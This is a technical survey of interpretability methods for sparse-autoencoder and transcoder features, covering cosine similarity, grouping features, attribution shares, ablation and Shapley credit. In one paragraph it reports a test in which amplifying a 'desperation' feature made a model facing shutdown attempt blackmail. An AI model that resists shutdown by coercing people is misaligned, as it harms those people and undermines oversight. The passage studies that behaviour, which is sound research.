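Decoder cosine compares the directions two features add to the residual stream, regardless of when the features fire. It is popular because it needs only the dictionary's weights, but it doesn't constrain how often the features fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly when two features with the same decoder vector never fire together, and also when two features with perpendicular decoder vectors always fire together.

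*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds two warnings. A decoder vector can point in exactly the right direction even if the encoder never fires when the concept is present. Researchers who match features by absolute cosine similarity will also accept a vector that points the opposite way. In one check, the matched feature had a weight of −0.82, and steering it in the assumed direction had a measured effect of zero. The sign matters for contributions too, because two active features with opposite decoder vectors push every target in opposite directions.

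Encoder cosine is more closely related to when a feature fires, but it can understate or overstate how similarly two features fire. If the stream's second coordinate is always zero, the encoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations, although their cosine similarity is only 0.71. Two features with the same encoder vector have a cosine similarity of 1, but if their thresholds differ, they can fire on very different numbers of tokens.

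### Comparing the effects

The effect of a decoder vector depends on how later layers process it. For a small change, let $J$ be the matrix that converts a change in the activations into a change in the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if $J$ is the same for every input, the similarity between the effects of ablating two features is

$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

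Suppose two features have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Their decoder cosine is 0, but each raises the output by the same amount, so $\cos(J d_j, J d_k)$ is 1. Using decoder cosine alone would miss that they have the same effect.

This measure cannot exceed the co-activation, so two features that fire on different tokens score near zero even if they have exactly the same effect when they fire. Zhang and Wang avoided this by adding the two determiner directions at the same positions, where the effects were nearly identical. The formula measures whether two features change the same outputs on the same inputs, while the experiment measures whether one could replace the other at a given position. A list of contributors for one input requires evidence about replacement, because it may contain shards that fired at different positions.

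Two contributors that agree on one prompt may not agree on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of steering varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

### Two features for "green"

Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe a clear disagreement between tests in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model for the colour of grass, in one word. Two of the active features in its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) fire on the word "green". Both had top examples from code about the colour, and the tokens they promoted most were all related to green. The two features fired on the same prompt token and came from similar middle layers.

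Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting Feature A left it unchanged.

To find the difference, the researchers looked at which later features each one feeds. They ranked these connections by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the measure that Ameisen and colleagues had used to filter out accidental connections:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

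Here $V_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight from source $s$ to target $t$, the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors the source writes before the target's layer. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Suppose the fixed weight is 0.5 and the target fires on two tokens, with activations of 1 and 3, where the source's activations are 2 and 4. The weighted average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3.5, so the TWERA is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. If the two features never fire together, the TWERA is zero, however large the fixed weight is.

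Feature A fed features for hex colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code and one that responds to the syntax for setting a colour. Feature B fed features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". If this explanation is right, Feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

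Both features are about green, but merging them would hide which one produced the answer. A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result. Three candidate features all promoted colour words. One seemed to represent colour in general, and another seemed to represent the red-green-blue triple used in computing. Only inhibiting the third, which feeds features for naming the colour blue, changed the answer.

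Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature, and varied the order of the candidates and the information supplied. The normalised rank of the correct feature is its position minus one, divided by the number of candidates minus one. It is 0 when the correct feature is ranked first and averages 0.5 for guessing.

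| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.8 and 0.355 to about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Top examples were therefore almost useless for these groups, and downstream features helped modestly. The researchers chose groups whose members were hard to tell apart, so the figures don't show how often similar descriptions mislead in general. Ten groups are also too few to measure the improvement precisely.

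Differences between features with similar labels can matter for safety. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Among several "desperation" features, one fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. Only amplifying the first feature made the model attempt blackmail.

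TWERA covers only the direct path through the residual stream, so it misses connections that run through attention. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two never fire together, so TWERA is zero even though the connection is strong.

### Low cosine between a cause and its effect

Decoder cosine can also be used to find a feature's causes, as Laptev and colleagues did with their flow graphs. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many causes this approach misses. They looked for triples of a state feature in the stream after one layer, an update feature in the next layer's MLP output, and a target feature in the stream after that MLP.

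They ran 20 million tokens through Pythia-160M, using dictionaries for layers 7 and 8. To find candidate triples, they compared the target's average activation when both other features were active with its average when each was active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[f_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[f_t]}{\text{std}(f_t)}$$

If the target averages 1 overall, 2 with the state feature, 2 with the update feature and 7 with both, the numerator is 4. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 gives a score of 2. A high score means the target averages more with both features than their separate effects would predict.

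For each candidate, Droste and colleagues then took the tokens where the state and update features were both active, removed the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, and measured the target again. They counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 met this threshold.

In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the state feature nor the update feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of the strong triples. But a high cosine did predict a strong effect. Among triples whose update feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

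The result for Gemma 3 4B was weaker. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of 231,198 triples between layers 21 and 22, and 12,139 had a strong effect. A cosine threshold of 0.7 missed 53.6% of these strong triples, and a threshold of 0.4 missed 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have included 68.2% of these strong triples.

Even a small change may meet the criterion for a strong effect if the target rarely fires. Suppose a target fires on one token in a thousand, always with an activation of 10. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of 0.63, or 6% of its usual activation, would count as strong. This assumes that the standard deviation covers all tokens, which the formula suggests but the paper doesn't specify. The ablation also removes only the update feature, so it doesn't test whether the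 state feature was necessary. In a separate experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature from 4,096 high-scoring pairs, and the update feature changed strongly in 91.9% of them.

These results show that cosine similarity misses causal links, but they don't show that it is a poor measure of meaning. A cause doesn't have to resemble its effect. If an MLP reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", the cosine between the two should be low because they mean different things. Showing that cosine is a poor measure of meaning would require pairs of features independently identified as equivalent, either by people or through interventions.

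A researcher who finds contributors by decoder cosine will mostly find ones that resemble the target, and therefore each other, so the list will look more redundant than the model's computation is. It is safer to find contributors by their contributions or by ablation before judging which ones have the same meaning.

### Grouping by hand

In attribution graphs, researchers merge similar features into *supernodes*, which are treated as single units. Ameisen and colleagues introduced supernodes for prompts such as one that makes a model complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because all three had positive edges to the same downstream features, and the only fact about the word that mattered for the acronym was that it starts with D.

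The researchers used different criteria for different groups. They grouped some features for firing in similar contexts, and others for promoting similar tokens or having similar edges. In general, they wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later features in the same direction. They tried clustering by decoder vectors and by the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and say it probably loses information.

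An edge between two groups is a weighted average over the members of the target group. The value averaged is the share of each member's input that comes from the source group, and the weight is the share that comes from outside the member's own group. Suppose one member gets all its input from outside its group, with 60% coming from the source group. Another gets 75% of its input from the first member and 10% from the source group. The edge is (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.35. The weighting reduces how much a member that mostly repeats another can lower the edge.

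Groups of features can reveal a role that no single feature has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, but each candidate fired on only some. A general statement about how the model produces the word therefore has to refer to a group. The members of that group change from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism.

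Groups also let researchers test features that can substitute for each other. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three such features with nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the output to placeholder text. Testing them one at a time would have missed this, and grouping features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors would not have put the three together.

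Intervening on a whole group of features cannot show which members caused the effect. One of Ameisen and colleagues' groups for Michael Jordan includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. They kept it because it shared the aspect that mattered on that prompt, but it would fit poorly in the group on most other prompts. Group size also affects the results. In the acronym graph, the group promoting D as the first letter had six features, while the group promoting A as the second letter had only one. Inhibiting that single feature had little effect until the researchers increased the strength fivefold.

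### Grouping automatically

Automatic methods apply one criterion consistently, but someone still has to choose it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by how they function on a set of prompts. For each neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It compares two neurons on both profiles, sets any negative similarity to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only when both are high. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary mean would be 0.5.

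Arora and colleagues chose this method partly because neurons with similar inputs often had opposite effects on the output. With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, essentially no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs when they applied k-means, a standard method, to the two profiles joined together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of "Austin" was 96.5% before any cluster was switched off. Switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered it to 52.7%, while switching off a cluster that inhibits southern capitals raised it to 98.4%. A group that mixed the two would have had a smaller effect than either part. But Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 here and 20 for a study of medical advice. The clusters were also only loosely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher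 scores mean more distinct clusters.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group features by their responses to a few extra prompts about the same concepts. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in every prompt goes in the Texas group, while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" goes in a group for saying "Austin". For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used these rules to sort 458 features into eight groups, whereas a human annotator had sorted 21 features into five.

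Both groupings passed much the same causal test. In questions about the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with their groups and for 38 with the human ones. The suppressed features came from the automatic method in both cases. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for at most six states. This is good evidence that both groupings captured something about Texas, but the test cannot show which features belong in the group when groups of such different sizes do equally well. The method was also less reliable on other questions, such as those asking for a painter's first name, where swaps succeeded only 18.9% of the time.

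In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini group features using only a description of each feature, without its layer, position or connections. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups scored at least about as well on interpretability as groups of similar size made by people. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it formed a group for the intermediate state or country.

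The method did much worse on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found that models add numbers along parallel paths, with some features tracking the last digit and others the rough size of the sum. GPT-5 mini formed 1,885 groups on about 200 addition problems, but only 12 had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named a digit or symbol in the prompt. In a sample of these graphs, a language model could still pick out a group's member from ten features 87% of the time. This score shows that a group's members have similar descriptions, but they may not do the same thing in the model.

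The instructions also determined what the groups could show. Patel and colleagues told GPT-5 mini never to form groups for grammatical or structural patterns. This makes the graphs easier to read, but they will not show a grammatical mechanism even if the model being studied used one. They also told GPT-5 mini to separate features for a concept from features that promote the concept's name, a distinction that grouping by topic alone would lose.

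### A rule for merging contributors

A researcher should merge two contributors only if they match in both what triggers them and what they affect, and should report the criterion used for each. The researcher can compare triggers using activations over a stated body of text, or the input tokens that each feature depends on. For their effects to match, the two features should also push the other relevant downstream features in the same direction, since every large positive contributor raises the target. The researcher should ablate them separately and together to test whether one can replace the other.

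The two "green" features fail this test because their effects differ, and the determiner features fail because their triggers differ, although they write nearly the same thing. The rule is therefore conservative. A researcher who cares only about what enters the stream could reasonably merge the determiner pair and say so. The three "Digital" features pass on the acronym prompt if the criterion ignores capitalisation, but they might fail on a prompt where capitalisation matters. Researchers should therefore report the prompts, the similarity measures and thresholds, and the number of groups if they chose it. They should also list each member's contribution beside the group's total, so readers can regroup the features under a different criterion.

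## How redundancy changes the share credited to top contributors

Researchers often judge an explanation of a feature by how much of its activation the first few contributors account for. If the contributions to a target feature, from largest to smallest, are $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and $T$ is a stated total, the top-$k$ share is

$$S_k = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k}{T}$$

A high share for a small $k$ suggests that a short explanation is enough. But the share also depends on what the total includes and on how many features the dictionary uses for each meaning.

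### Choosing the total

If shares are calculated as fractions of the net sum of the contributions, negative contributions can push the largest contributor's share above 100%. Suppose three features contribute 8, 4 and −7. The net sum is 5, so the largest contributor has a share of 160%. If the negative contribution were −11, the net sum would be 1 and the same contributor would have a share of 800%, although it would still contribute 8.

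Two other totals keep the share at or below 100%. The positive total sums only the positive contributions, while the absolute total sums the magnitudes of all contributions, and the top contributors are then ranked by magnitude.

| Total | Value | Top-1 share | Top-2 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 5 | 160% | 240% |
| Positive | 12 | 67% | 100% |
| Absolute | 19 | 42% | 79% |

The positive total omits the feature that contributes −7, which may be the main reason the target is only weakly active. The absolute total includes this feature but does not distinguish raising the target from lowering it. Its top two contributors, at 8 and −7, almost cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values to measure influence in attribution graphs, so their figures give the size of a node's influence but not its direction.

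A contributor's share also depends on whether the total includes the constant terms and the reconstruction error. In the earlier worked example, three features contributed 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6, and the constants added −0.8. The largest contributor supplied 53% of the features' total of 3.8, or 67% of the pre-activation of 3.0. If the reconstruction error added another 1.2, the largest contributor's share of the features and error combined would be 40%. Its share of the features alone would remain 53% regardless of the size of the error.

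### One meaning divided among several features

Suppose a target receives contributions that add up to 10. One feature supplies 6 of them, and four features with unrelated meanings supply 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The top-1 share is 60% and the top-3 share is 85%.

Now suppose a second dictionary for the same model has six equal copies of the main feature, each contributing 1. The concept still supplies 6 out of 10, but the largest contributor is now the unrelated feature at 1.5, so the top-1 share falls to 15% and the top-3 share to 35%. A reader who saw only this ranking would think the target had many small causes. Adding up the six copies before ranking restores the top-1 share to 60% and the top-3 share to 85%.

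More generally, if the dictionary divides a concept's share $s$ equally among $m$ copies, each copy has a share of $s/m$. In this example, no copy ranks first once there are five, because each then has a share of 12%.

An attribution cut-off can remove a concept whose attribution is split across several neurons. Arora and colleagues keep only the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of their target, which is the sum of the model's five highest output scores. Two neurons with 0.3% each would be dropped, even though a single neuron with their combined 0.6% would be kept. Grouping neurons after pruning can't recover them, so researchers who expect duplicates need to use a low cut-off or group before pruning.

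Grouping can also lower a share. If the features that contribute 8 and −7 belong to one group, the group contributes 1 out of a net total of 5, and the remaining feature becomes the top contributor with 80%. Both descriptions are correct, but the group's total hides two large effects, which is another reason to list the members' contributions beside it. The members' contributions have to be added, because averaging them would give the six copies a contribution of 1 instead of 6. Arora and colleagues average the members' profiles to write a label for the group, which works well for labelling.

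Shards share a direction but fire in different contexts, so they divide credit only when researchers average contributions over inputs. Suppose each of three shards supplies 6 of the 10 units on a different third of the inputs. The top-1 share is 60% on every input. But each shard's contribution averages 2 units over all inputs, so the top-1 share computed from those averages is 20%. Researchers who report an average should therefore state whether they averaged the shares or the contributions.

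### When a near copy accounts for almost everything

Redundancy can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the target is a layer-5 panic feature with a pre-activation of 10, and a near copy in the layer-4 state dictionary contributes 9.5. The top-1 share is 95%, but the reader learns only that the stream already contained the information one layer earlier. Dividing the same pre-activation among everything written to the stream might give 4 to the embedding, 2.5 to one MLP feature, 2 to another and 1.5 to the rest. Both lists are complete cuts, but the second explains much more about how the model computed the feature, even though its top-1 share is only 40%.

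Tracing the near copy back another layer may only lead to another near copy. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues built a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer and found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If the dictionary misses one link in such a chain, the researcher can't trace it any further back.

The Copenhagen features are transcoder features, so each one wrote to the stream again rather than only carrying a direction forward. In many models the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote. For example, a direction of strength 2 is a fifth of a stream of length 10 but a twentieth of one of length 40. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a model therefore has to keep amplifying information to keep it readable. If they are right, even a complete cut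 will often contain several features that write the same direction, and the later ones may contribute the most only because they write on a larger scale.

A very high top-1 share can still be informative if the contributor moved or transformed information. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature in a two-layer model that predicts "board" when the text repeats an earlier sequence. Over 10 million tokens, one attention head explained 94% of the variance in the feature's direct attribution, and most of what the head supplied came from earlier "board" tokens. This identifies the component that moved the information and where the information came from, which a high share for a near copy at the same position would not do.

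### Removing contributors one at a time or together

With ablation, the researcher doesn't have to choose a total, because they can measure how far the target falls. But the effects of separate ablations don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose three state features at successive layers are copies of one direction that the stream passively carries to the target. Removing the direction at any of the three layers keeps it from reaching the target, so each ablation eliminates the direction's whole contribution, and the three measured effects add up to 300%.

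When three components are backups for one another, each writes enough to produce the full response, and the response doesn't grow when more than one is active. Removing any one of them therefore changes nothing. The effects of the single ablations add up to 0% of the response, although removing all three eliminates it.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing each one alone | Sum of these effects | Effect of removing all three |
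|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three copies | 100% | 300% | 100% |
| Three equal contributions that add up | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Three backups, any one sufficient | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing only one feature at a time overcounts the effect of features in a chain and misses backups entirely. Removing all three together has the same effect in every row, so identifying the arrangement requires comparing single and joint ablations.

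Philosophers call this kind of redundancy *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, then neither rock counts as a cause. Most ablation studies rely on this definition, so they can miss causes that duplicate each other.

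In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Similarly, some attention heads in language models take over when a researcher removes the heads that normally perform a task. These backup heads are easier to find than overdetermining contributors, because the researcher can remove the components already known to matter and look for new ones that become important. With overdetermination, there is no first component to start from, and testing every combination is impractical because even 20 contributors have more than a million subsets.

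Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set of components step by step, and more varied interventions. For example, a researcher can activate a component on inputs where it is normally inactive and check whether the behaviour appears. This tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, which a researcher can't learn by removing the component if it has a backup. Zhang and Wang did this when they added the two determiner directions at positions where neither feature was active.

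How often true overdetermination occurs is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. Later deactivation experiments in Gemma 2 2B look like overdetermination, since most targets switched off only after every active predecessor was removed. But switching off is a yes-or-no outcome, so each removal may have lowered the target's activation without taking it below the threshold. In that case the causes were additive, and measuring the size of each drop would have shown this.

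Causation also isn't always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, an upstream feature may account for most of an intermediate feature, and the intermediate feature for most of the target, even though removing the upstream feature barely changes the target. Multiplying the two shares would then overstate the upstream feature's effect on the target.

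### Shapley values and duplicate features

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a compromise between testing contributors alone and testing them together. The researcher imagines adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect when it is added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_{i,\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{i,\pi})\right]$$

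Here $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the contributors in $S$ are present, and $S_{i,\pi}$ contains those that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The credits add up to the outcome with everything present minus the outcome with nothing present. A single ablation gives only the term in which $i$ comes last.

Shapley values give credit to backups that single ablations miss, but they don't distinguish between the arrangements in the ablation table. By symmetry, each component gets a third of the credit in all three rows. Shapley values also don't recombine credit that is split among copies. When contributions are additive, a contributor has the same effect regardless of the order in which contributors are added, so its Shapley value equals its contribution. The six copies in the main example would still get 10% each.

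When contributors interact, duplicating one can change how much credit the others get. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work this out for the input variables of a prediction model. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two variables and $C$ is an exact duplicate of $B$. Write $\Delta(B, A)$ for the effect of adding $B$ when $A$ is already present. Without the duplicate,

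$$\phi(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(B, A)$$

and with it,

$$\phi(B) = \phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta(B, A)$$

Suppose $C$ duplicates $B$, and adding it doesn't change what the model does. If $A$ and $B$ each produce 6 alone and 10 together, they partly overlap, and each gets a credit of 5 before $C$ is added. Adding $C$ lowers $A$'s credit to 4.67 and gives $B$ and $C$ about 2.67 each, or 5.33 in total. If $A$ and $B$ instead each produce only 2 alone but 10 together, adding $C$ raises $A$'s credit from 5 to 6 and leaves $B$ and $C$ with 4 between them.

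Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study the case where returns diminish, as in the example with overlap. They prove that under the Shapley value, a contributor can gain credit by appearing more than once. They compare it with the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible set of other contributors. In the example, $B$ has a Banzhaf value of 5 before duplication, and the two copies have 2.5 each afterwards, so their total doesn't change. However, $A$ falls to 4.5, so the credits add up to 9.5 instead of the full 10.

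Chains pose a similar problem. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ feeds $X_2$, $X_2$ feeds $X_3$, and $X_3$ feeds the outcome $Y$, with independent noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two provide no further information about $Y$. Yet if we add the variables from first to last, each explains one more unit of the variance in $Y$, while if we start with $X_3$, it explains all three units. Averaging over the six possible orders gives $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ about 11%, 28% and 61% of the credit.

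The order therefore determines whether the credit goes to the origin of the information or to the last variable to carry it. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. An exact copy further down the chain then gets no credit, which suits someone tracing a pass-through feature to its source. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. In a transformer, the order of the layers provides much of that knowledge, but it doesn't determine an order for duplicates within one dictionary.

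### What pruning keeps

The best-known figures on concentration come from pruning attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the most influential. With their default settings, pruning keeps about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Their measure of what the graph explains, the *completeness score*, is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from parts of the graph the researcher has kept, as opposed to reconstruction errors and pruned nodes. More influential nodes count for more. For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group", they report:

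| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The share of input that comes from within the set falls by 17 percentage points when the set shrinks from 236 nodes to 55, and by another 12 when it shrinks from 55 to 27. A fairly small set of nodes therefore receives most of its input from within the set. But many of the 55 nodes may have the same meaning, so 55 is an upper bound on how many distinct ideas a reader needs. It also doesn't measure how concentrated the inputs to a single target are.

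Chains also affect which nodes remain after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence by scaling the absolute edges into each node to add up to 1, multiplying them along each path, and adding up the paths. Suppose one concept supplies 60% of the output's input through a chain of three copies, and a second concept supplies 40% through one feature. Each copy has an influence of 0.6, because everything the first concept contributes passes through it. Excluding the embeddings, the chain has 1.8 of the total influence of 2.2, or 82%. Keeping the top 80% of this total would retain only copies of the first concept.

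Ranking features by their influence on the output can also discard the causes of an intermediate feature. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. In that circuit, a layer-3 feature for the next item in a sequence had no upstream causes. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and the new circuit contained features for individual numbers, lists of numbers, and increasing sequences. A share of the output and a share of a target feature therefore measure different things, even when both come from the same run of the model.

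### Ten features with 84% and fifteen with 31%

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how much results depend on which features a researcher ranks highest. It applies a five-stage method, from stating hypotheses to deploying features as monitors, to GPT-2 small. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the layer-9 residual stream at the last position of 2,000 prompts. Each prompt mentions two people, says that one of them gave something, and stops just before the recipient's name. About 87 features were active on each prompt.

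Munigety then kept only $K$ features, reconstructed the activation $h$ from them, and measured the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}(K) = 1 - \frac{\text{var}(h - \hat{h}^{(K)})}{\text{var}(h)}$$

The most active feature on each prompt explained 25% of the variance, the top ten explained 84%, and the top twenty explained 95%. Munigety also ranked features by how much more they fired when a particular person was the recipient than when the same person was the giver. The top ten by this measure explained 21.2%, and all fifteen tested explained 30.7%.

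Part of this gap comes from how the two sets were chosen. The ten most active features can differ on every prompt, whereas the fifteen name features are fixed. A feature for Mary explains little when the recipient is Tom, so most of the fifteen probably contribute very little on any one prompt. The remaining variance may also have little to do with names, since the activation has to represent the place, the object and the sentence structure. Both percentages measure how well features reconstruct an activation, not their shares of a target feature's pre-activation.

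The ablations measure importance more directly. The model normally scored the right name about 3.7 logits above the wrong one. Removing a single name feature lowered this gap by about 0.7 on prompts where that person was the recipient. Removing all fifteen lowered the average gap over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name 98.4% of the time. The network may have redundant pathways, as Munigety concludes, but this experiment is weak evidence for them. The fifteen features mostly fire for different names, so removing them all is not much different from removing one or two on each prompt. The remaining preference could come from backups or from other features whose contributions add up.

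Among the ten features that Munigety tested individually, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when ablated (correlation −0.56). The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, but removing it caused a loss of only 0.34 logits. The feature for Jane had a ratio of about 19, and removing it caused a loss of 1.16 logits. Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that ranking by selectivity can put features with smaller effects first.

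Zhang and Wang report very different figures from Munigety's. Across the dictionaries they studied, the ten most frequently firing features accounted for a median of only 7.8% of the activation on an input, and the top 30 for 13.0%. Each dictionary's top features were the same for every input, and the dictionaries were trained on general text rather than one type of sentence. In 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design for GPT-2 small, sparser dictionaries had more dominant features. A higher top-$k$ share may therefore come from a stricter sparsity setting in training rather than a simpler computation in the model.

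### Shares before and after merging

The worked example shows how merging contributors with the same meaning would change a target's top-$k$ share if the copies were exact. For real features, no published study appears to report this share both before and after merging.

Birardi and Paulo provide the closest comparison. Their graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas had 1,182 features. Completeness was 0.83 when they kept only the 458 features grouped by their automatic method, and 0.70 when they kept only the 21 grouped by a person. The two versions contain different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. But it suggests that a few hand-picked features can account for much of the input to important nodes, and that hundreds more add relatively little by this measure.

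Birardi and Paulo also found that influence was a poor guide to which features could change the answer. In the swaps to Austin, the sets of most influential features did far worse than the groups, although they carried between 1.09 and 2.93 times as much influence. Across all 2,450 swaps between states, grouped features succeeded 72.8% of the time and the most influential features 4.2%.

Grouping also leaves many contributors out. In 100 graphs for similar questions about capitals, the method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of MLP neurons. These percentages count units and don't measure their influence, so the ungrouped units could matter a great deal or hardly at all. If researchers report each group's share of the grouped total, they omit the ungrouped units, which they could avoid by including those units in the total.

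### The share left to reconstruction error

Reconstruction errors can account for a large share of the influence in an attribution graph, and longer chains increase the loss. Besides completeness, Ameisen and colleagues report a *replacement score*, the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output entirely through features. On one prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37.

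A chain of near-copies adds steps without adding new concepts, and each step loses some influence to error. If features supply 80% of the input at every step and errors supply the rest, 64% of the influence can be traced back through two steps but only 41% through four. Redundancy can therefore make an explanation look less complete as well as less concentrated.

Part of the error can be predicted from the original activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fit a linear map from the activation to the error vector, using existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They suggest that the predictable part includes features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, so a larger dictionary could turn some of it into labelled contributors.

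The rest of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers examined, the part of the activation that neither the dictionary nor the linear map could explain stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at fixed sparsity. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it was about 12% of the variance. Extending the trend for the dictionaries alone suggests that even a vast one would leave almost 19% unexplained. Neither part of the error can be ignored, because both increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

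Engels and colleagues reduced the error by using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model. A dictionary may therefore miss some information that an earlier dictionary captured. If so, the error sometimes contains another copy of a labelled feature, and part of that feature's credit goes to a node that nobody can label. The test of disappearing features in GPT-2 small found no sign of this, so the effect may depend on the model or on the type of feature.

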